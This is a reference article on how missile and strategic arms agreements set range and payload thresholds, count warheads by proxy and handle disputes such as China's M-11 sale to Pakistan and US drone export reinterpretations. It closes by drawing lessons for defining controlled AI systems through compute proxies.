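# Thresholds and counting rules in missile and strategic arms agreements, and their use in defining controlled AI systems

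## What missile agreements limit and why they count by proxy

Missile agreements restrict the rockets and aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons over long distances. Most of them cap the arsenals of the states that sign, and one restrains what its members export. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted their first limits on strategic weapons, which are built to strike the other side's homeland. Russia later took over the Soviet obligations.

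The quantities that matter most in missile agreements are hard to observe. The damage a missile force could do depends on the number of warheads inside closed nose cones. Whether an exported rocket threatens a third country depends on how far it would fly with a lighter load than the seller advertises. Negotiators therefore limited things they could count or measure, and wrote rules relating them to the quantities they were worried about.

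### The missile and its parts

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts along an arc. A cruise missile is held up by its wings, like an aeroplane. The definitions annex to START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, distinguishes them in much the same way. The annex, the State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, classifies a missile by how it travels "over most of its flight path".

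The agreements classify ballistic missiles by range. A land-based missile that can fly more than 5,500 km is an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM. A submarine-carried missile with a range above 600 km is a submarine-launched ballistic missile, or SLBM. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Talks treaty, reproduced in the State Department's *SALT II* (1979), bases the 5,500 km threshold on the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union.

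A launcher is the device that holds, readies and fires a missile. It may be an underground silo, a truck, a railcar or a submarine tube.

The front section of the missile sits at the top, under a shroud, and contains one or more reentry vehicles, each of which carries a weapon back through the atmosphere to its target. A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries several and can send each to a separate aim point. By 1979 the Soviet Union had flown its RS-20 missile with ten reentry vehicles, and the United States had flown its Poseidon submarine missile with fourteen.

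Throw-weight is the weight of everything a missile sends toward its targets. Under SALT II, it included the reentry vehicles, the devices that aim and release them, and penetration aids, such as decoys, for getting past defences. Two missiles with the same throw-weight can carry different loads, such as one large warhead or several small ones, so throw-weight limits a missile's load but doesn't show the number or size of its warheads. To make it harder to fit more reentry vehicles on the same missile, SALT II barred each side from flying an existing type of multiple-warhead ICBM with reentry vehicles lighter than the lightest it had already tested on that type.

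The START I annex uses a numerical threshold to separate the rocket from its load. A section of the missile with its own engine counts as a stage only if it can add more than 1,000 metres per second to the speed of what it carries.

The last term, national technical means of verification, refers to a state's own satellites, radars and electronic listening systems, which it operates from outside the other state's territory. The phrase appeared in the 1972 agreements as a euphemism for spy satellites, according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, points out that the two powers would run these systems with or without a treaty, because they supply basic intelligence. A treaty can make them work better. In SALT II, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide things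 from them, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*.

### What a satellite can count

A satellite can photograph the lid of every silo in a field of Minuteman IIIs, the American land-based ICBM. Morić and Korda (2025) judge in *Inspections without Inspectors* that large-scale construction of new silos is now nearly impossible to conceal. If the owner agreed to open a silo's lid as the satellite passed, the picture could also show whether there was a missile inside, but not how many warheads the missile carried.

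The number of warheads on a Minuteman III has varied. By 1979 the United States had tested the missile with seven reentry vehicles but deployed it with no more than three. Today all 400 deployed missiles carry one each. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that about half of them could carry three. If 200 missiles were loaded with three warheads and the rest kept one, the force would grow from 400 warheads to 800, but satellite photographs would show the same 400 closed silos before and after. Submarines pose the same problem with larger numbers, since each American submarine missile carries four or five warheads on average and has room for eight.

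Without inspections, intelligence agencies can gather enough evidence about warhead loading to suspect a violation, but not enough to settle whether one occurred. The State Department reported that Russia may have slightly exceeded its warhead limit during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this assessment relied on national technical means, such as remote sensing, because inspectors no longer had access. According to NTI's *The End of New START*, the department also reported three years in a row that it could not confirm Russian compliance with the warhead limit without inspections.

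Morić and Korda propose two ways to limit warheads without inspectors. The parties could agree on a fixed number of warheads for each kind of delivery vehicle. Or the owner could uncover the reentry vehicles while a satellite passes overhead. The image would give an upper limit, but nobody could tell from it which objects were nuclear and which were decoys.

Early negotiators mostly counted launchers instead of missiles. SALT II limited each side to a total of 2,400 missile launchers, heavy bombers and ballistic missiles carried by bombers, due to fall to 2,250. A launcher is a fair proxy for a missile only if each launcher has one missile, so the treaty needed supporting rules to prevent a state from expanding its force without adding launchers. The parties agreed not to develop rapid reloading systems or store spare ICBMs at launch sites beyond normal needs, which they defined as one missile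 per launcher. They also agreed not to increase a silo's internal volume by more than 32 percent when modernizing it, which restricted the size of the missile it could hold.

In 1991, START I defined a warhead as "a unit of account" for counting toward the treaty's limit of 6,000. The number of warheads counted under the treaty could therefore differ from the number actually on the missiles.

By the American standard Woolf describes, a treaty is effectively verifiable if the United States can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond to it. A proxy count can meet this standard if it is off by a few warheads, but not if it lets a state double its force undetected. Woolf also considers treaty language more central to verification than satellites and inspectors, because analysts rely on the definitions to know what to look for. When the wording is unclear, better photographs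 do not help much, and political leaders end up deciding whether an ambiguous activity is a violation.

### Four drafting tasks

The work of writing such rules comes down to four tasks, and the rest of this reference takes them in order.

1. Set a threshold: the drafter picks a measurable property and a number that decides whether an item is controlled, such as the 300 km range and 500 kg payload that mark out the most strictly controlled missiles in the export arrangement.
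2. Count what is hidden: the drafter fixes how much each item adds to a limited total, either by attributing an agreed number of warheads to every missile of a type, as in START I, or by having the owner declare the actual load of each missile, as in New START.
3. Decide what is a new type: because owners keep modifying their missiles, the drafter lists the measurements, and the size of change in each, that turn an old design into a new one.
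4. Tell variants apart: when two versions of the same type fall under different limits, the drafter requires a difference between them that the other side can see.

### The agreements and their present state

Five agreements supply most of the examples.

- **SALT II (1979)** was a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. They signed it on 18 June 1979, and the US Senate never approved it. Both governments undertook to respect its limits anyway, until President Reagan renounced them in May 1986.
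- **The Missile Technology Control Regime (1987)** is a voluntary export arrangement. Its members apply common guidelines when they decide whether to sell missiles and missile technology abroad, and no treaty binds them to do so.
- **The INF Treaty (1987)**, on intermediate-range nuclear forces, was a treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, as the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) records.
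- **START I (1991)** was a treaty between the same two powers. It entered into force in late 1994 and expired on 5 December 2009.
- **New START (2010)** was a treaty between the United States and Russia, in force from 5 February 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, so for the first time since 1972 no treaty caps the strategic nuclear weapons of the United States or Russia. The two sides halted inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, while promising to stay within its central limits.

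In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. It expired without a formal American answer (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*), and President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead. Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did. This is a unilateral statement of policy, with no inspections or data exchange to verify compliance. The incentive to abandon it is considerable. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each side loaded its existing missiles and bombers to capacity, though it thinks this highly unlikely.

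The latest diplomatic step came on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no time frame, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and laid out no steps toward limits on their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds yet for early disarmament talks among the three, the state outlet RT reported in *Рябков* (2026). China has never joined an agreement that limits strategic nuclear arms. As of December 2026 there were no negotiations with Russia or China in any format, the Arms Control Association's director wrote in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear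 Disarmament?* (2026).

Of the five agreements, only the export arrangement still operates. The counting rules in the other four are now drafting precedents with a long record of use and dispute.

### Why drafters of AI agreements look at these rules

Interest in international agreements on AI has grown while nuclear arms control has shrunk. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs institute, says that concern about military AI and AI safety has created momentum for cooperation outside the traditional formats. Reuters reported that after the Shenzhen meeting Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing.

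Drafters of a treaty on AI guardrails face the same problem that silos posed for missile negotiators. Satellite images show large data centres, and a centre's demand for electricity gives some idea of its size. Governments can also track the number of chips that leave factories. None of this reveals what a model trained in a data centre can do, just as the lid of a silo does not reveal what the missile beneath it carries. Drafters therefore use proxies such as the number and performance of the chips, or training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They then face the missile negotiators' four tasks, the first of which is setting the threshold.

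## Setting and revising the 300 km and 500 kg threshold

Under the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a rocket or drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km belongs to Category I, the items that member governments have agreed to export only rarely. Seven governments announced the arrangement in April 1987, and 35 now take part. They have kept both numbers, but the rules around them have changed, first by agreement among the members and later through decisions by the United States alone.

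### Where the numbers came from

American officials began to worry about missile programmes in developing countries in the late 1970s. South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, and India launched a satellite rocket in 1980 (Ozga, 1994, *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*). In November 1982 President Reagan signed a directive to hinder the spread of missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons, and officials then had to decide which missiles met that description.

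*The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier 1995) is a first-hand account of what followed. Richard Speier joined the Pentagon in 1982 to start its non-proliferation office and spent ten years designing and negotiating the regime. In the foreword, Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warns that Speier disliked the State Department. This bias matters less for the origin of the 300 km and 500 kg figures, because they came from Speier's own department.

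On 3 June 1983, a Pentagon working group settled on three parameters for a "nuclear-capable" missile. Tom Karako's essay *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2025) reprints Speier's description of the meeting.

The group based the payload threshold on an estimate by a staff member of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory that the lightest bomb a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. It chose 500 kg, near the bottom of that range. If it had chosen 1,000 kg, a state with an 800 kg bomb could have bought a missile that could carry the bomb but fell below the threshold. At 500 kg, this was possible only for bombs at the lightest end of the estimate, between 450 and 500 kg.

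The group chose the range by looking at a map of Korea, the smallest theatre in which it expected nuclear-armed missiles to appear. A planner there would need a range of about 300 km to keep launchers well back from the demilitarized zone and still hit targets well beyond it.

The third parameter was accuracy. The group wanted to control missiles that would land within 10 km of their target at least half the time. With a larger error, a 20-kiloton bomb aimed at a spread-out city would do significantly less damage.

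The definition of a complete missile no longer includes accuracy, so a missile that meets the range and payload thresholds falls in Category I however inaccurate it is. The accuracy figure remains in the rule for guidance systems. The annex published with the U.S. government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1993) puts a guidance set in Category I if its error is 3.33 percent of the range or less, which is 10 km at a range of 300 km.

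Later explanations of the numbers are less precise. Bowen (1997) says in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* that the 300 km referred mainly to distances in the Middle East. According to Ozga, a Canadian government release said that 300 km matched most theatres where a nuclear missile might be used, and that it was also a convenient and achievable figure on which to base export controls. The other governments probably saw it in much the same way, since they had to accept a number that an American working group had already chosen.

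Space rockets were harder to agree on than the two thresholds. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit uses nearly the same technology as a ballistic missile, so the United States wanted to control both. Bowen reports that it took about 18 months to persuade the other Group of Seven countries. Controls on space rockets meant regulating civilian goods as well as munitions, and they threatened joint space projects and relations with developing countries. Under the compromise, space launchers that meet both thresholds count as Category I, but governments promise in the guidelines not to impede national space programmes that could not contribute to weapons delivery systems.

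The negotiators left out crewed aircraft, although a fighter-bomber can carry a nuclear weapon just as a missile can. At the 1987 press conference, an American official said that missiles offered far more speed and surprise than aircraft. He added that comparable controls on the aircraft market weren't feasible, because it had existed for decades and was worth tens of billions of dollars a year. The exclusion became important again when drones came to resemble crewed aircraft.

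### What crossing the line does

Under the guidelines, a government must apply a "strong presumption to deny" any request to export a Category I item. Before approving an export, it must obtain binding assurances from the buyer's government and itself take responsibility for ensuring that the item is used only for its stated purpose. Category I also covers major parts such as rocket stages, reentry vehicles and large engines. A system that contains a Category I part is also in Category I, unless nobody could separate, remove or copy the part.

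Members apply a stricter rule to production facilities for Category I items, and will not authorize any transfer of these facilities "until further notice". Speier (1997), in *Prepared Statement by Richard Speier Before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing*, explained that it makes no sense for a non-proliferation regime to create new suppliers of the most sensitive items.

Category II is a much longer list of propellants, materials, instruments and other components, most of which have civilian uses. Governments review these exports case by case and may approve them. The members also follow a "no undercut" policy, under which they all deny an item once one of them has denied it.

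The threshold's reach depends on its wording as well as its numbers. Category I covers systems "capable of" carrying 500 kg to 300 km, and the annex defines that phrase to include equipment that nobody configured or modified for the purpose. Because the test is capability rather than purpose, a buyer cannot avoid it by calling a missile a weather rocket. For production facilities, the annex uses the phrase "specially designed", which it defines far more narrowly. A machine counts as specially designed to make a missile component only if it cannot make other components, so the definition excludes general-purpose machine tools.

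Crossing the threshold also has consequences that the guidelines do not mention. Since 1990, US law has imposed sanctions on foreign firms that contribute to the spread of Category I systems, though not on transfers that a member government has approved. American diplomats pressed several governments to give up missiles above the threshold as a condition of joining the regime. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, credits diplomacy based on the standard with helping to end missile programmes in Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. He adds that changes of government and the end of the Cold War also helped in nearly every case.

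### Lighter payloads and the intent rule

A weakness in the 500 kg payload threshold became clear after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for a variety of missiles. Such warheads can be much lighter than a crude nuclear bomb, so a missile with a payload capacity well below 500 kg could deliver them.

The obvious response was to lower the thresholds, which British members of parliament had already suggested. A minister replied in June 1990 that there were no plans to do so, according to Hansard (1990), the parliamentary record. A year later, another minister said that the parameters existed to stop the delivery of nuclear weapons and that the government would need to look carefully at any change, according to Hansard (1991). A lower payload limit was also impractical because chemical agents fit on small rockets, which the regime's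 member states regularly sold abroad. Any limit low enough to cover chemical warheads would also have covered much of that ordinary arms trade.

In 1992 and 1993 the partners therefore kept the 300 km and 500 kg thresholds and made three other changes. They widened the regime's stated purpose from nuclear weapons to all weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological). They added Item 19 to Category II, covering complete missiles that can fly 300 km with any payload. They also extended the strong presumption of denial to any missile, listed or not, if the exporting government judges that the buyer intends to use it to deliver such weapons.

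| What the missile can do | 1987 rules | 1993 rules | 1993 rules if the exporter judges it intended for weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry 500 kg to 300 km | Strong presumption of denial | Strong presumption of denial | Strong presumption of denial |
| Reach 300 km, but only with less than 500 kg | Not listed as a complete system | Case-by-case review | Strong presumption of denial |
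| Not reach 300 km with any payload | Not listed as a complete system | Not listed as a complete system | Strong presumption of denial |

The middle row shows the effect of using one parameter instead of two. When a missile must meet both the range and payload figures to count, a seller can avoid the rule by keeping the missile below either one. Item 19 drops the payload condition and therefore covers many more missiles. Near-automatic refusal would have been hard to apply that broadly, so the partners applied it to missiles that meet both figures and treated those that meet only the range figure more leniently.

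The intent rule has no lower limit, which is its strength, but each government has to apply it by judgment. Under the guidelines, governments use "all available, persuasive information", so two governments with different intelligence can reach opposite conclusions about the same buyer. For example, Argentina said that its Condor II rocket, with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 km, was for launching satellites, while American intelligence concluded in 1988 that the project was meant to supply 200 missiles each to Iraq and Egypt. West European firms had been supplying the project with technology, although several of their governments belonged to the regime.

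The 1993 guidelines applied the strong presumption of denial to Category I transfers "regardless of their purpose", words that do not appear in the earlier version reproduced in FAS's *Fighting Proliferation*. After 1993, any rocket above the threshold received the strictest treatment because of its capability alone, and a rocket below it could receive the same treatment because of its intended use. Drafters should probably include both tests if they can, because a number gives sellers a predictable answer and an intent test covers the cases the number misses.

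### Drones outgrow the definition

The 1987 definition already named target and reconnaissance drones alongside cruise missiles. This caused little disagreement while few drones could carry 500 kg for 300 km. By the late 2010s, large surveillance drones such as the American Reaper and Global Hawk met the definition, and governments wanted them for border patrol and counterterrorism. The thresholds also covered unmanned helicopters, blimps and high-altitude balloons if they were big enough. None of these aircraft resembles a cruise missile, but a definition based only on range and payload treats them the same way.

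Christopher Ford, then the US assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation, set out the American case for revision in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020), where "UAS" stands for unmanned aerial systems, or drones. He argued that the presumption of denial shut members out of a growing market in drones that posed little nuclear threat, and left that market to suppliers outside the regime, who attached fewer conditions to their sales. He also argued more generally that even the wisest standard suffers with time if it depends on fixed technical parameters.

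In March 2018 the United States nonetheless proposed adding another parameter, maximum speed. Drones with a maximum speed below 800 km per hour, other than cruise missiles, would receive Category II treatment. The proposal defined cruise missiles, which the annex had not done, and took the maximum speed from existing airworthiness standards, so that exporters and licensing officers would look up the same figure instead of arguing over test flights.

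Negotiations with the other partners lasted more than two years and included five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries. The United States lowered its proposed speed to 700 km per hour, to leave a wider gap below the speeds of known cruise missiles, and agreed to exclude drones specially designed for stealth. The proposal still failed, because a single partner can block a change. Ford complained that at least one participant, which he did not name, opposed whatever the United States suggested.

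Speed is a reasonable proxy for some dangers but a poor one for others. A slow drone is an unattractive way to deliver a nuclear weapon against air defences, but it might be effective at spreading chemical or biological weapons, which the regime had covered since its 1993 revision. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) calls the speed test's effect on proliferation unclear. It also cites two RAND studies that played down the danger of states converting drones into cruise missiles.

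### American changes since 2020

On 24 July 2020 the United States stopped waiting and applied the speed test to its own exports, using the original 800 km per hour instead of the compromise figure. Ford reasoned that the policy already excluded cruise missiles by name, so it needed no extra margin between them and drones. Slower drones would no longer face the strong presumption of denial, though officials would still review each sale and could refuse it. The Biden administration kept the policy.

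On 3 January 2025, President Joe Biden issued a national security memorandum directing agencies to be more flexible about certain Category I missiles, drones and space launchers for partners with strong export controls. This change was based on the buyer rather than the system. Crowell & Moring's *Biden Administration Updates Policy Guidance for the Implementation of the Missile Technology* (2025) notes that the memorandum still excluded complete production facilities. Karako considers the memorandum potentially broader than either of President Trump's changes because it covered missiles as well as drones, but he found it unclear whether officials had put it into practice.

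On 15 September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and abandoned the reasoning behind the speed test. The State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft, under its general policy on conventional arms sales. Saudi Arabia was the most immediate beneficiary. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the change would make it possible to sell the country more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers.

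The first changes of 2026 concerned smaller aircraft. On 20 January the US Commerce Department eased licensing for several kinds of civil drone. *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements for Certain Civil UAV Exports* (Barker, 2026) reports that these include drones that can fly 300 km with lighter payloads, the class that Item 19 brought under control in 1993. According to DroneXL (2026), the easing for long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers applies only to sales to close partners.

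China, which promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines but has never become a member, revised its own rules later in the year. From 18 November 2026 it requires a licence to export drones with specified characteristics and some engines and autopilots, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). The commerce ministry cited non-proliferation obligations and said it would approve applications that met its requirements.

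### Whether one state may reinterpret the rule

Ford defended the 2020 decision as a correct reading of the existing text. He argued that a presumption of denial is not a prohibition because evidence can overcome it, as it can the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. The guidelines partly support his reading. They leave each export decision to the "sole and sovereign judgment" of the exporting government and prohibit outright only the transfer of production facilities.

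But the same paragraph allows other Category I exports "only on rare occasions". The 2020 policy overcame the presumption of denial in advance for every drone below a given speed, rather than case by case on evidence about each export. The 2025 policy has even less basis in the text. It reviews drones as if they were fighters, but the regime's exemption is for crewed aircraft, and Item 1 lists reconnaissance drones by name among the controlled items.

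Critics worried more about the precedent the decision set than about its wording. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, said in 2020 that it would let other states ignore international restraints. She also doubted the commercial case for it, because buyers were moving to smaller drones that Category I did not cover (Kimball, 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy* reports that close American allies had explicitly asked Washington not to act alone.

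In February 2018, Van Diepen warned that if members relaxed the rules for drones because armies now used them in ordinary operations, the same argument would later be used for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. Karako made that argument in a 2025 essay, describing both missiles and drones as everyday weapons and calling for a strong presumption of approval when close allies want to buy or build long-range missiles. A bill in Congress would remove the presumption of denial for NATO members and several other allies.

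Karako makes a serious case for revising the rule. When the regime began, the Soviet-designed Scud was the only widespread ballistic missile above the threshold, and a missile programme was a good sign that a state wanted nuclear weapons. Precise guidance has since made missiles useful with ordinary explosives, and Iran and North Korea, once targets of the controls, now supply Russia. Refusals also encouraged some allies, including South Korea and Turkey, to build their own industries. But none of this requires one member to change the rule alone, and Ford himself said that agreement among all the partners would have been better.

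The regime's structure made unilateral change likely. MTCR (2017), the regime's handbook, explains that the partners make collective decisions by consensus, but each partner makes licensing decisions at its own discretion. A dissatisfied member can therefore easily change its own licensing practice, even though it cannot change the threshold without the other partners' agreement. Speier raised part of this problem in 1997, two years after Russia joined, when he told the Senate that a member could cause mischief with its veto and that the regime had no procedure for expelling one. The partners have reached consensus on technical clarifications, such as a common method for calculating a cruise missile's range, but they have not revised the threshold, which the MTCR website still gives as 300 km and 500 kg.

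A threshold that is easy to amend risks being loosened repeatedly and then abolished. The United States also limited South Korea's missiles through a bilateral agreement, which the two governments could change whenever both wanted to. They raised the permitted range from 180 km to 300 km, then to 800 km in 2012, and abolished the limits in 2021. To make thresholds adjustable but harder to abandon, drafters could let a large majority of members change the figures, or set an expiry date so that members have to renew or replace them. Such provisions matter more where technology changes quickly, as it does with AI chips. Without them, the text stays the same and the largest exporter decides how to interpret it.

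## Measuring a missile against a range limit

A missile flies farther with a light warhead than with a heavy one, and a test flight may end well short of the distance the missile's fuel would allow. A limit of 300 km or 500 km is therefore ambiguous unless the drafters specify how to measure range. Two long disputes, one over a Chinese missile sold to Pakistan and one over a Russian cruise missile, arose because the parties relied on different measures.

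### Declared, demonstrated and inherent capability

A missile's declared capability is the range and payload that its owner or seller states, for instance in a sales brochure. Other governments can easily obtain these figures, but the seller has a strong incentive to choose figures that suit its interests.

A missile's demonstrated capability is the farthest it has flown in tests. Foreign radars and satellites can often measure this without the owner's help. But the owner decides how far each test goes and can deliberately keep it below a limit.

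A missile's inherent capability is the range its design could achieve with its existing fuel, engine and structure, whatever range the owner has declared or tested. This is closest to what a threatened neighbour cares about but the hardest to establish, because outsiders have to calculate it from weights and engine data they rarely see in full.

The INF Treaty measured range differently for ballistic and cruise missiles (Reagan Library 1987). It defined a new ballistic missile's range by demonstrated capability, as the maximum distance to which its owner had tested it. It defined a new cruise missile's range by inherent capability, as the distance it could fly in its "standard design mode" before running out of fuel. The difference probably reflects what outsiders can observe. They can track a ballistic missile from launch to impact, but a cruise missile can circle over a test range or come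 down with fuel left, so a test may not show how far it can fly.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) uses inherent capability to measure the range of both rockets and drones or cruise missiles. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines range as the maximum distance a system can travel in stable flight, fully fuelled, in still air. For a rocket, governments assume the trajectory that takes it farthest. For a drone or cruise missile, they assume a one-way trip at the most economical speed and height. The definition disregards operating restrictions and the reach of data links, so a seller cannot claim a range of 200 km for a drone just because its operator would lose contact with it at that distance.

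Under the same annex, a missile's payload includes more than its warhead. If a ballistic missile's reentry vehicle separates in flight, the payload covers much the same things as throw-weight. If the missile stays in one piece, the payload includes the munition, its fuzes and any supports that a technician could remove without weakening the missile. A missile with a 480 kg munition could therefore have a payload above 500 kg.

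### How range changes with payload

A rocket's final speed depends on the ratio between its mass at launch and its mass when the fuel runs out. Removing part of the payload reduces both masses by the same amount, which raises the ratio. The missile ends its burn at a higher speed and coasts farther.

The simplified estimate below is for a missile that weighs 3,800 kg at launch and carries an 800 kg payload 280 km. In this estimate, range equals speed squared divided by gravitational acceleration (9.81 metres per second squared), and the assumed effective exhaust speed is 2.3 km per second.

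1. To reach 280 km, the missile needs a speed of √(280,000 × 9.81), or about 1,657 metres per second.
2. The rocket equation sets final speed equal to exhaust speed times the natural logarithm of the mass ratio. Dividing 1,657 by 2,300 gives 0.72, which corresponds to a mass ratio of 2.06.
3. The missile therefore weighs about 1,849 kg when its fuel runs out, and has burned 1,951 kg. Without the 800 kg payload, the empty missile weighs 1,049 kg.
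4. With a 500 kg payload and the same fuel, the missile weighs 3,500 kg at launch and 1,549 kg at the end of the burn. The mass ratio rises to 2.26 and the speed to 1,875 metres per second.
5. The new range is 1,875² ÷ 9.81, or about 360 km.

| Payload | Mass at launch | Mass after the burn | Final speed | Estimated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 3,800 kg | 1,849 kg | 1,657 m/s | 280 km |
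| 710 kg | 3,710 kg | 1,759 kg | 1,717 m/s | 300 km |
| 500 kg | 3,500 kg | 1,549 kg | 1,875 m/s | about 360 km |
| 300 kg | 3,300 kg | 1,349 kg | 2,058 m/s | about 430 km |

The missile's range passes 300 km once the user removes about 90 kg of payload, when the payload is still well above 500 kg. It therefore meets both Category I thresholds by a clear margin, although the seller states a range below the limit.

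The estimate ignores air resistance and the Earth's curvature, and treats the missile as a single stage that burns all its fuel at once. The exhaust speed is a guess, but it has little effect on the result because the calculation starts from a missile known to reach 280 km. Any value from 2.0 to 2.6 km per second gives a range between about 354 and 365 km.

### The M-11 sale to Pakistan

The example uses the weights and distances of the M-11, a Chinese ballistic missile built mainly for export. China unveiled it in 1988 and reportedly flight-tested it in 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1996). The launch weight comes from CSIS's *DF-11* (the Chinese army's name for the missile). The range of 280 km with an 800 kg payload comes from Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*. A manufacturer's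 brochure reportedly gave nearly the same figures, 800 kg to just under 300 km, according to the Wisconsin Project's *China's Missile Sales to Islamabad Worry Washington*.

China argued that the M-11, with a range of 280 km, fell below the regime's 300 km limit. The United States answered that it would fly more than 300 km with a 500 kg payload. China was using the declared range with the warhead as sold, while the United States was using the missile's inherent capability.

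China's reading had some support in the rules it had promised to follow. The Wisconsin Project points out that China's early 1992 pledge referred to the regime's original 1987 version. Only in 1993 did the members clarify that governments should take account of the trade-off between range and payload. But the 1987 definition already covered missiles "capable of" meeting both the range and payload figures, which is hard to reconcile with counting only the advertised warhead.

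CSIS gives a maximum range of 300 km with a 500 kg payload, which is lower than the simplified estimate. The Congressional Research Service also describes the M-11 as having two stages, so the single-stage calculation is only a rough guide. The Chinese argument still fails, because the limit applies to missiles that can carry "at least" 500 kg to "at least" 300 km, and a missile that exactly matches both figures is in Category I.

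Reports of the sale appeared in April 1991, after American intelligence spotted M-11 launch vehicles in Pakistan. In June the Bush administration sanctioned two Chinese companies, China Great Wall Industry Corporation and China Precision Machinery Import-Export Corporation. It refused export licences for high-speed computers, missile technology and satellites that China was to launch.

In November 1991 Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing to negotiate. He told reporters that China intended to observe the regime's guidelines and that the Americans understood this to cover the M-11. No Chinese official appeared with him, and China's public statements did not name the missile. The United States lifted the sanctions in March 1992, after the Chinese foreign minister sent a written assurance that the governments did not publish at the time.

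The agreement soon broke down. In September 1992 President Bush decided to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan, and China said it would reconsider its missile pledge. By December, newspapers reported that American analysts had seen about two dozen M-11s in Pakistan. Some American officials argued that if China had modified the missiles, it might not have broken its promise.

On 24 August 1993, the Clinton administration determined that China had shipped M-11 equipment, though not complete missiles, to Pakistan. It imposed two years of sanctions on Pakistan's defence ministry and on Chinese aerospace organisations (11 according to the Congressional Research Service, ten according to the Wisconsin Project). Because the sanctions law applied only to Category I missiles and their parts, even these milder sanctions depended on how the United States measured the M-11.

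American satellite makers, who relied on Chinese rockets for launches, lobbied against the sanctions, and the administration soon offered to lift them in return for a firmer promise. In a joint statement signed by the two governments on 4 October 1994, China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying at least 500 kg to at least 300 km. The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) explains that the ban covered any missile that could generate enough energy to carry 500 kg for 300 km, whatever range and payload the seller had demonstrated or advertised.

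China's promise was stricter than the regime's rule because it was a ban rather than a strong presumption of denial. But it was also narrower, because it covered only complete missiles, whereas both rounds of sanctions had punished the sale of components. On components, China only reaffirmed its general commitment to the guidelines.

*US, China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports* (Scherr, 1994) reports that Secretary of State Warren Christopher described the test more broadly at the signing, saying it also covered missiles that could be adapted to meet the threshold "through modification". That is much more open-ended than a test based on the energy of the missile as built. CSIS records that China later lengthened the missile by a metre and added about 400 kg, giving it a range of 500 to 600 km with a 500 kg payload. If inherent capability included changes on that scale, many short-range missiles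 would exceed the threshold. Drafters need to specify how much rebuilding a test allows, and an advantage of the energy test is that it allows none.

The two sides never agreed in public on what the definition meant for the M-11. The Congressional Research Service treats the joint statement as settling that the missile was covered, but Wolfsthal notes that Chinese officials never admitted this. His caution seems justified, because a government can accept a formula and still dispute the weights that go into it.

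Agreement on the formula also did not settle the facts of the sale. Most of the American intelligence community reportedly believed that more than 30 M-11s were in crates at Pakistan's Sargodha air base, but its satellite photographs showed only the crates. A finding that China had sent complete missiles would have triggered harsher sanctions. One official complained to the Wisconsin Project that the State Department wanted a photograph of a rocket marked "M-11". In 2000 the United States waived sanctions for China's past help to Pakistani and Iranian missile programmes in return for new Chinese commitments, according to a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

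### Missiles built just under a limit

Other exporters have chosen figures that are harder to challenge. Russia advertises the Iskander-E, the export version of its Iskander ballistic missile, with a range of 280 km and a 480 kg warhead. India and Russia gave the early BrahMos, their jointly developed cruise missile, a range of 290 km and a 200 to 300 kg warhead.

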